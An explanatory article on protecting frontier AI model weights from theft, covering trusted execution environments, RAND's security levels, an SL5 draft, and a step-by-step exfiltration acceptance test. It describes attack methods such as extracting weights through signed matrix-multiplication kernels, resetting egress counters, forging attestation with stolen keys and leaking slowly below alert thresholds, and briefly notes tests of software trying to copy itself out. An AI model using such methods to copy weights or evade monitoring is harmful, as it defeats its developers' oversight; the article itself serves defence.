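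*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a Substack explainer by elsiejang1, describes code that only decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs the response. The code must be unable to output the weights, the key or any intermediate values. This restriction suits an inference server but rules out much interpretability research.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed on the value of confidential computing, which uses TEEs to protect data in use. RAND expected it to be a major improvement if companies implemented it correctly. It judged this feasible in the near term, though not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

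A thorough audit is realistic only for a small program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models. It contains no secrets, so every party can inspect its source code, and it shouldn't need to change often. They advise starting from an empty container image and adding only the libraries it needs.

A generic program receives the model's architecture as data after the hardware has measured the code. An attacker who could alter that data might make the program copy a layer's weights into the output. The encryption therefore has to make changes to the model file detectable as well as hide its contents.

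This scheme works badly for a fine-tuning job whose code researchers edit every day. Each edit produces a new measurement and would need a new audit, so the company would have to slow the researchers down, approve code it has barely read, or move the changing code somewhere without access to the weights.

### The SL5 draft's rules on code

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same principle through two controls from NIST's catalog. Under CM-7(5), which covers authorized software, the draft bans unapproved code and interactive coding in weight enclaves (parts of a network, not TEEs). NIST notes that a list of approved programs can cover scripts, drivers and individual libraries as well as whole applications. That would make it harder for an approved program to load unapproved code after it starts.

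Researchers would try out new code elsewhere, without direct access to the weights, and submit the finished version for testing and signing.

SI-7(15), on code authentication, extends the signature requirement to accelerators, which must verify a signature on everything they run. This includes operator binaries, small programs that each perform one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. Thiergart and colleagues also call for repeated attestation checks with tamper-evident logs.

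### Approved operations combined into a leak

Signatures on individual programs don't prevent composition attacks, because they don't determine the order in which the programs run or the data they work on. An attacker who takes over the host machine may control both.

Suppose an accelerator holds a weight matrix *W* and accepts a signed program that multiplies *W* by any vector the host supplies. Inference consists largely of such multiplications. Let *e*ᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position *i* and 0 everywhere else. Then

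*W* *e*ᵢ = column *i* of *W*.

The attacker supplies the standard basis vectors *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on as inputs to the matrix multiplication, and copies each result to the host. For a layer with 16,000 inputs, 16,000 multiplications return every weight in the matrix. Thiergart and colleagues propose two methods that might prevent this.

#### Checking the sequence of tasks

Dhar, Thorens and colleagues (2024), in *ASCEND-CC*, built one of them on the Ascend 910A, a Huawei accelerator, by changing its firmware. Most of the researchers worked at Huawei. Their design doesn't require trusting the host, or even a TEE on its CPU. It assumes that a model's owner and user are separate parties, each sharing a secret key with the accelerator (*K*ₘ for the owner and *K*ᵤ for the user).

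The design uses message authentication codes (MACs), which are checksums that only someone with the key can compute:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and the programs *B*₁ to *B*ₙ, and computes *S* = MAC(*K*ₘ; *B*₁, …, *B*ₙ) over the programs in their approved order. The user receives *S*.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the accelerator and writes a queue of tasks. Each task gives the memory address where its program starts.
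3. The host sends these addresses to the user, who returns *P*₁ = MAC(*K*ᵤ; addresses) and *P*₂ = MAC(*K*ᵤ; *S*).
4. When the host gives the command to run the model, the accelerator cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task queue.
5. The accelerator recomputes *P*₁ from the addresses in the queue. It then decrypts the programs at those addresses and recomputes *S* and *P*₂ from them. If either result differs from the user's, it stops.
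6. If both match, the accelerator decrypts the weights and runs the model. It encrypts the answer with the user's key before it lets the host read that part of memory.

If the host inserts an extra copying task or changes the order of the programs, step 5 fails. Step 4 has to come before the weights are decrypted, or the host could read them between decryption and step 4.

The MACs cover which programs run and in what order, but apparently not the addresses of the data each program uses. Other rules fill part of this gap by letting the host copy out only the output area, where the data is encrypted with the user's key. A host that cooperates with a dishonest user might still get around these rules, so a company adopting the design should probably include the data addresses in the check. Dhar and colleagues provide only an informal security analysis, and they exclude side channels.

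The protection generally added less than 0.1 percent to running time for Llama models with 7 billion to 13 billion weights. For GPT-Neo, which has only 125 million weights, it added 16 percent for inputs of 50 tokens and 0.91 percent for inputs of about 2,000. The relative overhead falls as the model's own computation takes longer. Loading GPT-Neo took 50 to 71 percent longer. Decryption reached at most 6.1 GB a second, so an accelerator could decrypt enough weights to fill its 32 GB of memory in about five seconds.

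The researchers tested models that fit on one accelerator and processed one request at a time. The example model would need at least 63 such accelerators, and its weights and intermediate results would need protection on the links between them. An AI company also couldn't add this design to its chips without the manufacturer's cooperation, because the accelerators run only firmware the manufacturer has signed.

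#### Verified fused kernels

The other candidate, a fused kernel, doesn't need the manufacturer's help. A kernel is a program that runs on an accelerator, and a fused kernel combines several operations. If one kernel accepts tokens and returns only the next token, the host can't separately call the matrix multiplication inside it. Engineers then have to verify that none of the permitted kernels can leak data, alone or in combination.

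Fewer kernels make this easier. A host that can call 200 kernels in any order has about 10²³ possible sequences of ten calls, compared with 59,049 for a host that can call only three. Engineers would reason about what each kernel can write and where, rather than test every sequence, and with only three kernels they would have far fewer interactions to consider.

Thiergart and colleagues expect fused kernels to make an organization's software more complex. They also call it an open question whether either method is practical for training, fine-tuning and interpretability research. Inference seems the easiest case because it repeats much the same operations for every token. Interpretability researchers often need new operations on the weights and activations, and a kernel flexible enough to support those operations might also let a thief extract the weights.

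Both methods protect approved code from a hostile host. If the approved sequence or the fused kernel contains a backdoor, the company still depends on the audit to find it.

### A proposal to authorize each release

A key service typically checks attestation when a job starts, but the job may keep sending out data for weeks. In the draft *Beyond Attestation*, Das (2026) argues that attesting the environment doesn't authorize each later release of data from it.

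This proposal comes from one person, Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India. Das submitted it as an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards. Such drafts expire after six months, and the IETF says people should cite them only as work in progress. *Sangam Das' Statement about IPR related to draft-das-rats-frontier-model-extraction* (2026), part of the IETF's official record, discloses a related patent application with no granted claims.

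Under the draft proposal, sensitive data stays inside the protected environment until a separate check approves that particular release, based on what the data is, where it is going and how much has already left. A gate at the boundary blocks sensitive data that lacks this approval. The proposal covers weights and internal information such as logits and activations, but does not restrict a model's ordinary answers.

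Das points out that a count of outgoing data has to be kept somewhere an attacker can't roll it back. Suppose a research environment may send out 20 GB a year and keeps the running total inside a virtual machine. An attacker who restores a snapshot from January resets the total and can send the same amount again. The gate also has to cover every exit, including debugging tools and direct transfers between accelerators.

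The draft describes an architecture but doesn't define a protocol or a chip. An egress gateway with a cap and output review already does much of what Das proposes, as long as an attacker can't bypass it or reset its records. Approving each release also wouldn't detect weights hidden in an answer the company has approved.

A companion draft, *Attestation-Bound Execution Finality for AI Accelerators and Confidential Workloads* (Das, 2026), makes a similar argument about actions, such as an AI agent's request to delete a database. It distinguishes a workload's identity from trust in its environment and from permission for a particular operation. Das accepts that attestation is adequate for its own purpose and proposes using it as one input when deciding whether to allow each operation.

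### What accelerators protected in 2026

Around the start of 2026, Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only major accelerators with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the chip, according to elsiejang1. AMD's GPUs could join a TEE on the CPU, much like the fallback that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. A company representative had confirmed that Google's TPUs did not yet support confidential computing, and public documents showed no equivalent protection on Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

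Some companies use several kinds of chip, as Anthropic does with Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. If a company runs the same model on all of them, a thief can attack the least protected copy. The company could restrict its most sensitive weights to chips with a TEE, but it would then have fewer machines to run them on.

Nvidia introduced confidential computing on its H100 in 2023. The H100 blocks outside access to the GPU's memory but does not encrypt the data there. Some control messages also travel unencrypted, and the timing of data transfers may reveal information. H100s do not support confidential computing for large training runs.

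Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt traffic between GPUs that work together, and elsiejang1 describes it as beginning to address training. But Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification still depend on a TEE on the CPU, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, so a flaw in the CPU's protection can also endanger the weights on the GPU. The SL5 draft calls for the accelerator to control memory isolation and code verification itself. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell, would extend confidential computing across a rack of 72 GPUs.

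The slowdown seems modest for inference. In a 2024 benchmark of the H100, Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found an overhead below 7 percent for most typical language-model requests, and almost none for the largest models and longest inputs. Most of the extra time went on moving data between the CPU and the GPU. These figures are a poor guide to large training runs, in which many GPUs continually exchange data over links that also need encryption.

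### Physical attacks on TEEs

An attacker with physical access to the machine may be able to defeat the TEE. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They built a probe for less than $1,000, placed it between a server's memory module and its motherboard, and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The Intel and AMD TEEs they attacked always produced the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. The researchers used these repetitions to recover secret keys, including keys that sign attestation documents. They showed that an attacker could use the attestation keys to undermine attestation for Nvidia's confidential GPUs too, and run AI workloads without the protection users believed they had.

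Intel and AMD responded that their products' protections do not cover physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it did not plan to release a fix. Nvidia's threat model also excludes physical attacks.

Stolen signing keys are especially damaging to key release. An attacker with one can sign a document stating that the approved inference server is running in a TEE, while running a program that saves the weights to disk. If the key service accepts any genuine processor, the attacker could extract the signing key from a server bought for the purpose. The attacker would still need the encrypted file and a connection to the key service, but would not have to tamper with any of the company's machines.

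A company can block this shortcut by keeping a register of its processors and having the key service check each attestation document against both that register and the list of approved programs. The attacker then has to get a probe into one of the company's own servers, and guards, locked racks and cameras can make that much harder.

RAND's conditions for SL4 include a TEE protected against physical attacks, and the H100 lacks that protection. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection around the accelerator's processor cores and memory, where data is unencrypted during computation. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop, so AI companies need to request them while manufacturers are still designing the chips. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

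## Choosing and testing controls at each security level

The controls a company needs depend on the attackers it expects. RAND's 2024 benchmarks list the measures that make up a rough minimum for each security level, and each level includes everything from the levels below it. The table lists only the measures that affect a job with permission to read the weights. RAND offers the benchmarks as a guide, not a standard that a company can pass.

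| | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and zero trust | "Initial" tier, hardware login keys | "Advanced" tier, no permanent access for anyone | "Optimal" tier, automatic checks on every device | Same tier, nobody works on the system alone |
| Interfaces to the weights | Relevant staff only, with every use logged | Only interfaces that make copying hard | Simple special-purpose hardware | An isolated network or a sealed device |
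| Output limits | None | About 1% of the weights' size a year where researchers run their own code | About 5% a year across all connections, enforced by hardware | 50 GB a month from the isolated network by any route |
| Review | Outside testers examine the system | Sampled checks of traffic, two approvals for sensitive code | Alerts for unfamiliar traffic, 24-hour wait for interface changes | Several people approve anything that leaves |
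| Confidential computing | None, but encrypted storage and transfer | No addition | A TEE for weights in use, when available | In production, weights stay inside a tamperproof TEE |
| Isolation | Servers only, no laptops | A few central stores on dedicated machines | A physically separate setup with few connections | No outside network, except for production |
| Independent layers | None specified | 2 | 4 | 8 |

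The tiers in the first row come from the Zero Trust Maturity Model of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Under zero trust, a system verifies every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network. Workload identity applies this verification to programs. SL4 already requires the maturity model's highest tier, so at SL5 RAND tightens the rules for people and keys instead. For example, if someone loses a key to the weights, nobody can recover it.

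Identity requirements therefore rise with each level, but no level relies on them alone. RAND warns that extra investment against one kind of attack, such as running unauthorized code, does not make up for gaps against another, such as physical access or bribery. Even if a company issued correct certificates to all 400 job types in the example cluster, a technician could still steal the weights on an unencrypted backup disk.

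The last row is harder to satisfy than it looks. A layer counts as independent only if the security team believes it would hold after an attacker had completely defeated all the others. Malicious code inside a reader job passes the certificate check, the store's list and the attestation check, so together these three don't count as even one layer against this attacker. That leaves the egress cap and output review, which count only if they run on machines the reader can't control. Even then, the two are not fully independent, because review works much less well without a cap.

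### What the output limits mean for the example cluster

For the 2 TB model, SL4's limit of 5 percent comes to 100 GB a year, or 0.27 GB a day. The example cluster's cap of 10 GB a day is about 36 times that. Even with compressed replies and summarized logs, its normal traffic of 0.75 GB a day would be nearly three times the limit, so the cluster can't serve 200,000 people a day and stay within it. However, RAND says setting the right threshold needs more research.

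The SL5 limit of 50 GB a month, or 600 GB a year, is looser than the SL4 limit for this model because it is a fixed amount rather than a share of the weights. Since SL5 includes the SL4 measures, a company should apply whichever limit is lower.

RAND suggests setting limits as if the weights were at most a tenth of their actual size, because a thief might compress them or take only part of the model. This would reduce the example cluster's SL4 allowance to 10 GB a year.

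### The SL5 draft's network and weight enclaves

The March 2026 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes how to lay out the buildings and machines for SL5, which RAND's SL5 list does not cover. The layout is for a company whose models are close to automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that much of a model's value at that point comes from the company's own use of it and less from selling access. The expected attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion.

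The draft has two main areas, one inside the other:

- The *SL5 Network* has no connection to any outside network. It can include several data centers and offices, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.
- *Weight enclaves* are isolated areas within that network for training, inference and other work that needs the weights. Each enclave must fit within one facility.

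Experiments that AI models design and run stay outside the enclaves. A protected model inside an enclave might write an experiment's code and send it out through the capped connection. A confined machine with few privileges in the wider network then runs the code, and the results can return to the model because the cap applies only to outbound data. If the code is malicious, it can't read the protected weights. This arrangement suits experiments on smaller models. An experiment that needs the protected weights has to run inside the enclave, where all code must pass testing and be signed first.

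This design also requires two accelerators in an enclave to prove their identities before they exchange data. Each uses a key built into its chip and doesn't rely on its host machine, so an attacker with root on that machine shouldn't be able to impersonate an accelerator.

The draft bars public access to anything on the SL5 Network, so a company could use an SL5 model internally but could sell access only to other models. RAND instead expects companies to serve SL5 models to customers from sealed devices that do not exist yet. In *Security*, a talk given ten months before the draft, Thiergart (2025) listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5.

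### Costs and open questions

Training across several sites would suffer most, because the sites would have to exchange large updates on disks. If a training step takes ten seconds and a courier makes one trip a day, each site takes 8,640 steps between exchanges, whereas conventional training combines the results after every step. Training in a single facility avoids the problem, but the power and space available there limit the size of the run.

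Research would also slow down. If testing and signing took four hours, a researcher who used to try twenty small changes in a day could try about two on the protected model. Thiergart warned in the talk that separating information as strictly as US government programs usually do would reduce productivity prohibitively, and that few leading engineers would move to the desert to be near a data center. The draft partly addresses the location problem by allowing secure offices in places such as San Francisco, but those offices would have no wireless devices, almost no windows and at least two authorized people present at all times.

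Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, or whether any long-distance link can withstand the most capable states, even with two encryption devices. They have also not settled whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, or whether a company's certification of its own building provides much assurance. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely a company can monitor its staff.

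The task force behind the draft wants US companies to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. It also says that, on the current path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research.

### How far the experts agree

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who disagreed more at each higher security level. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more security, some wanted slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures.

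They disagreed about what security could achieve at SL4 and SL5. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 benchmark was enough to stop every attacker, and others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture.

The experts also agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which matter most. RAND's benchmarks therefore give a company a reasonable checklist but little help in ranking the items on it. Many experts independently raised the importance of modern, well-built security infrastructure, one of the few points on which this happened, because it lets a team monitor its systems and put other controls in place. This supports investing in job identity, even though job identity can't stop compromised code that is authorized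 to read the weights.

### Where leading developers stand

Companies do not publish their security levels, so public estimates come from outsiders. In May 2025, Thiergart thought most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, described frontier companies' security as "broadly equivalent" to SL3.

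The newest estimate is slightly lower. The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026, that both companies were at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), which covers the same report, places both below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account.

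Anthropic's own statements are better evidence. According to Faisal, its August 2026 risk report still left sophisticated insiders and states with novel attacks out of scope, and added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, meets that standard. Anthropic is therefore fairly clearly below SL4. The exclusion also suggests a gap at SL3, because RAND's definition of that level includes insiders. A compromised reader job resembles such an insider, so it may fall largely outside these safeguards.

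CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI. This is a reason to doubt that SL3 security extends across the whole company, but companies protect some systems better than others, and breaking into one is not the same as reaching the weights.

### An acceptance test

A company that has implemented every measure in a benchmark may still not know how much data a compromised reader could send out. It can find out by running a harmless job that imitates a compromised reader. The job has a valid identity, so the test measures only the controls that still apply after identity checks succeed.

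1. Create a 2 TB file of random numbers and store it under the same rules as the real weights. Random numbers don't compress, which makes it easy to count how much of the file gets out.
2. Build a job that loads this file and sends parts of it to a machine that the company owns outside the cluster. Approve and sign the job in the usual way.
3. Issue its identity through the same system as the other readers' identities, but let it read only the dummy file. Run it on a node reserved for readers.
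4. Get written permission for every transfer. Don't tell the staff who answer alarms when the test will happen.
5. Try each known exit separately, then all of them together. These include replies, logs, backups, crash reports, remote sessions, requests to software repositories, and any link to another data center.
6. For each attempt, record how many bytes arrive outside, how long the first alarm takes, how long it takes to revoke the job's identity, and when the last byte arrives.

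The time of the last byte matters because a job can keep sending the copy in its memory after staff revoke its identity.

#### Calculating the loss

The most a thief can take in one attempt is the cap multiplied by the time it takes to stop the transfer. Suppose the test job uses the full 10 GB a day and staff need six hours to stop it:

10 GB per day × 6/24 day = 2.5 GB.

How serious that is depends on how small the thief can make the model.

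| Copy the thief wants | Size | Share that leaves | Attempts needed for the whole copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2 TB | 0.125% | 800 |
| About one bit per weight | 125 GB | 2% | 50 |
| Compressed 100 times | 20 GB | 12.5% | 8 |

Nobody has shown that a model still works after 100-fold compression, so the last row is a cautious assumption. As the last column shows, a thief who returns eight times could collect the whole 20 GB copy even if staff stopped every attempt within six hours, so the company should keep a running total across incidents.

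RAND doubts that 1 percent of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, though it warns that this could change. A strict limit would therefore be 1 percent of the smallest plausible copy, or 0.2 GB in the example. The result of 2.5 GB is more than 12 times that limit. To stay within it under a cap of 10 GB a day, staff would have to stop the transfer within 29 minutes. They would have almost five hours under a cap of 1 GB a day, and about 17 hours under SL4's cap of 0.27 GB a day. A company can choose between a faster response and a lower cap, depending on which costs less.

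#### Testing a slow transfer

A job that suddenly uses the whole cap is easy to notice, so the company should also test a slow leak. In the example, normal traffic is 0.5 GB a day below the alert thresholds for both the total and the logs, so a job that adds 0.4 GB a day to the logs triggers neither alert. After 30 days it has sent 12 GB, nearly five times as much as in the fast test, and after 50 days it has sent the whole 20 GB copy.

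Counting traffic separately for each job should catch this, since 0.4 GB is 80 times what the real fine-tuning job normally sends in a day.

#### Passing and failing

The cluster passes if it meets all of these conditions:

- The number of bytes that arrive outside matches the gateway's count.
- The total stays below the cap even when the job uses every exit at once.
- In both the fast and the slow test, an alarm identifies the job responsible.
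- No more than 0.2 GB gets out before the transfer stops.
- After revocation, the store refuses the test job while the other readers keep working.
- If the company uses attestation-based key release, changing one file in the approved program is enough to make the key service refuse it.

If more data arrives than the gateway counted, some of it left through an exit that the cap doesn't cover. This is the most serious failure because it invalidates the loss calculation. It is also a bad sign if staff revoke the identity and close the incident while data is still leaving.

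A test can appear to succeed without showing that the controls would stop a theft. If the store refuses the test job at the start, the test hasn't checked the exits. An alarm may also go off only because the job contacted an unfamiliar address, so the company should repeat the test with a destination that its jobs already use. One option is its own Hugging Face account, since the fake model that JFrog found sent stolen data to Hugging Face.

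One successful test is also weak evidence. Even if the company runs the test 20 times and detects every attempt, the true miss rate could be as high as about one in seven, at 95 percent confidence.

#### How this fits RAND's and NIST's tests

At SL4, RAND asks for both automated and manual exfiltration attempts. In the automated attempts, software inside the protected setup continually tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. In the manual attempts, a team starts at the server that holds the weights and searches for creative ways out, and the company closes any route the team finds. The acceptance test can run automatically, but it uses only known exits, so it can't replace the manual search.

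The SL5 draft bases its hardware cap on NIST's control SC-7(10), which also requires exfiltration tests at a frequency the organization chooses. It would make sense to run the acceptance test after every change to the network or the readers. For the most important systems, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, recommends quarterly attack exercises led by US intelligence and military agencies. Some of these would start with an insider's credentials.

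Companies have little reason to wait until SL4 to run the simple version, which needs a dummy file, a small program and a few days of work. A company at SL2 may learn more from it than one at SL4, because its list of exits is probably less complete.

### What to add first when money or staff are short

RAND generally recommends getting one level's controls working well before paying for the next, because costs rise steeply. At SL3 it expects a security team of at least two dozen people or 5 percent of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and at SL4 about 100 people. A small company that buys an SL4 product without the people to run it may gain little.

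For the example cluster, a sensible order would be:

1. Find every copy of the weights and move them into central storage. Give each job type its own identity, cut the list of readers, reserve nodes for them and require a second person to approve their launch.
2. Put a cap and an alarm around the reader nodes, make sure someone can stop a transfer at any hour, and run the acceptance test.
3. Remove outside code from the remaining readers.
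4. Recompute a sample of replies and review exported files.
5. Add attestation-based key release.

The first step is mostly administrative, and RAND calls central storage a prerequisite for many other protections. The second comes earlier than in RAND's benchmarks, which do not require a limit on all connections until SL4. It belongs earlier because it works against a compromised reader however the attacker got in. Staffing matters as much as equipment, because cutting the time to stop a transfer from six hours to 30 minutes reduces the loss twelvefold, the same as lowering the cap from 10 GB to 0.83 GB a day. Key release comes last because a compromised reader still receives the key, and because it works best once the readers are small and rarely change.

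Some cases justify a different order. If a public chatbot's daily output is as large as its weights, a cap on outgoing data would delay theft by only hours, so the company should first clean up the code that reads the weights and recompute replies. A cap also does little to protect a small model or a secret training method, so limiting who can read it matters more. A company that runs its model on rented machines may want key release right after job identity, since other people operate the hardware.

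A company that may need SL5 within a few years also can't leave the slowest work until last, since buildings and new chip features take years. RAND accepts starting this work while the company is still working on lower levels. Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centers would cost tens of billions of dollars and suggests starting with small pilot sites that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, such a site could also house a model that turns out, after training, to need much stronger protection.

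The acceptance test may change the order of controls. If the alarm goes off after ten minutes but the transfer continues for six hours, better detection won't help much. The company may only need to give the engineer on call permission to cut the connection without waiting for a manager.
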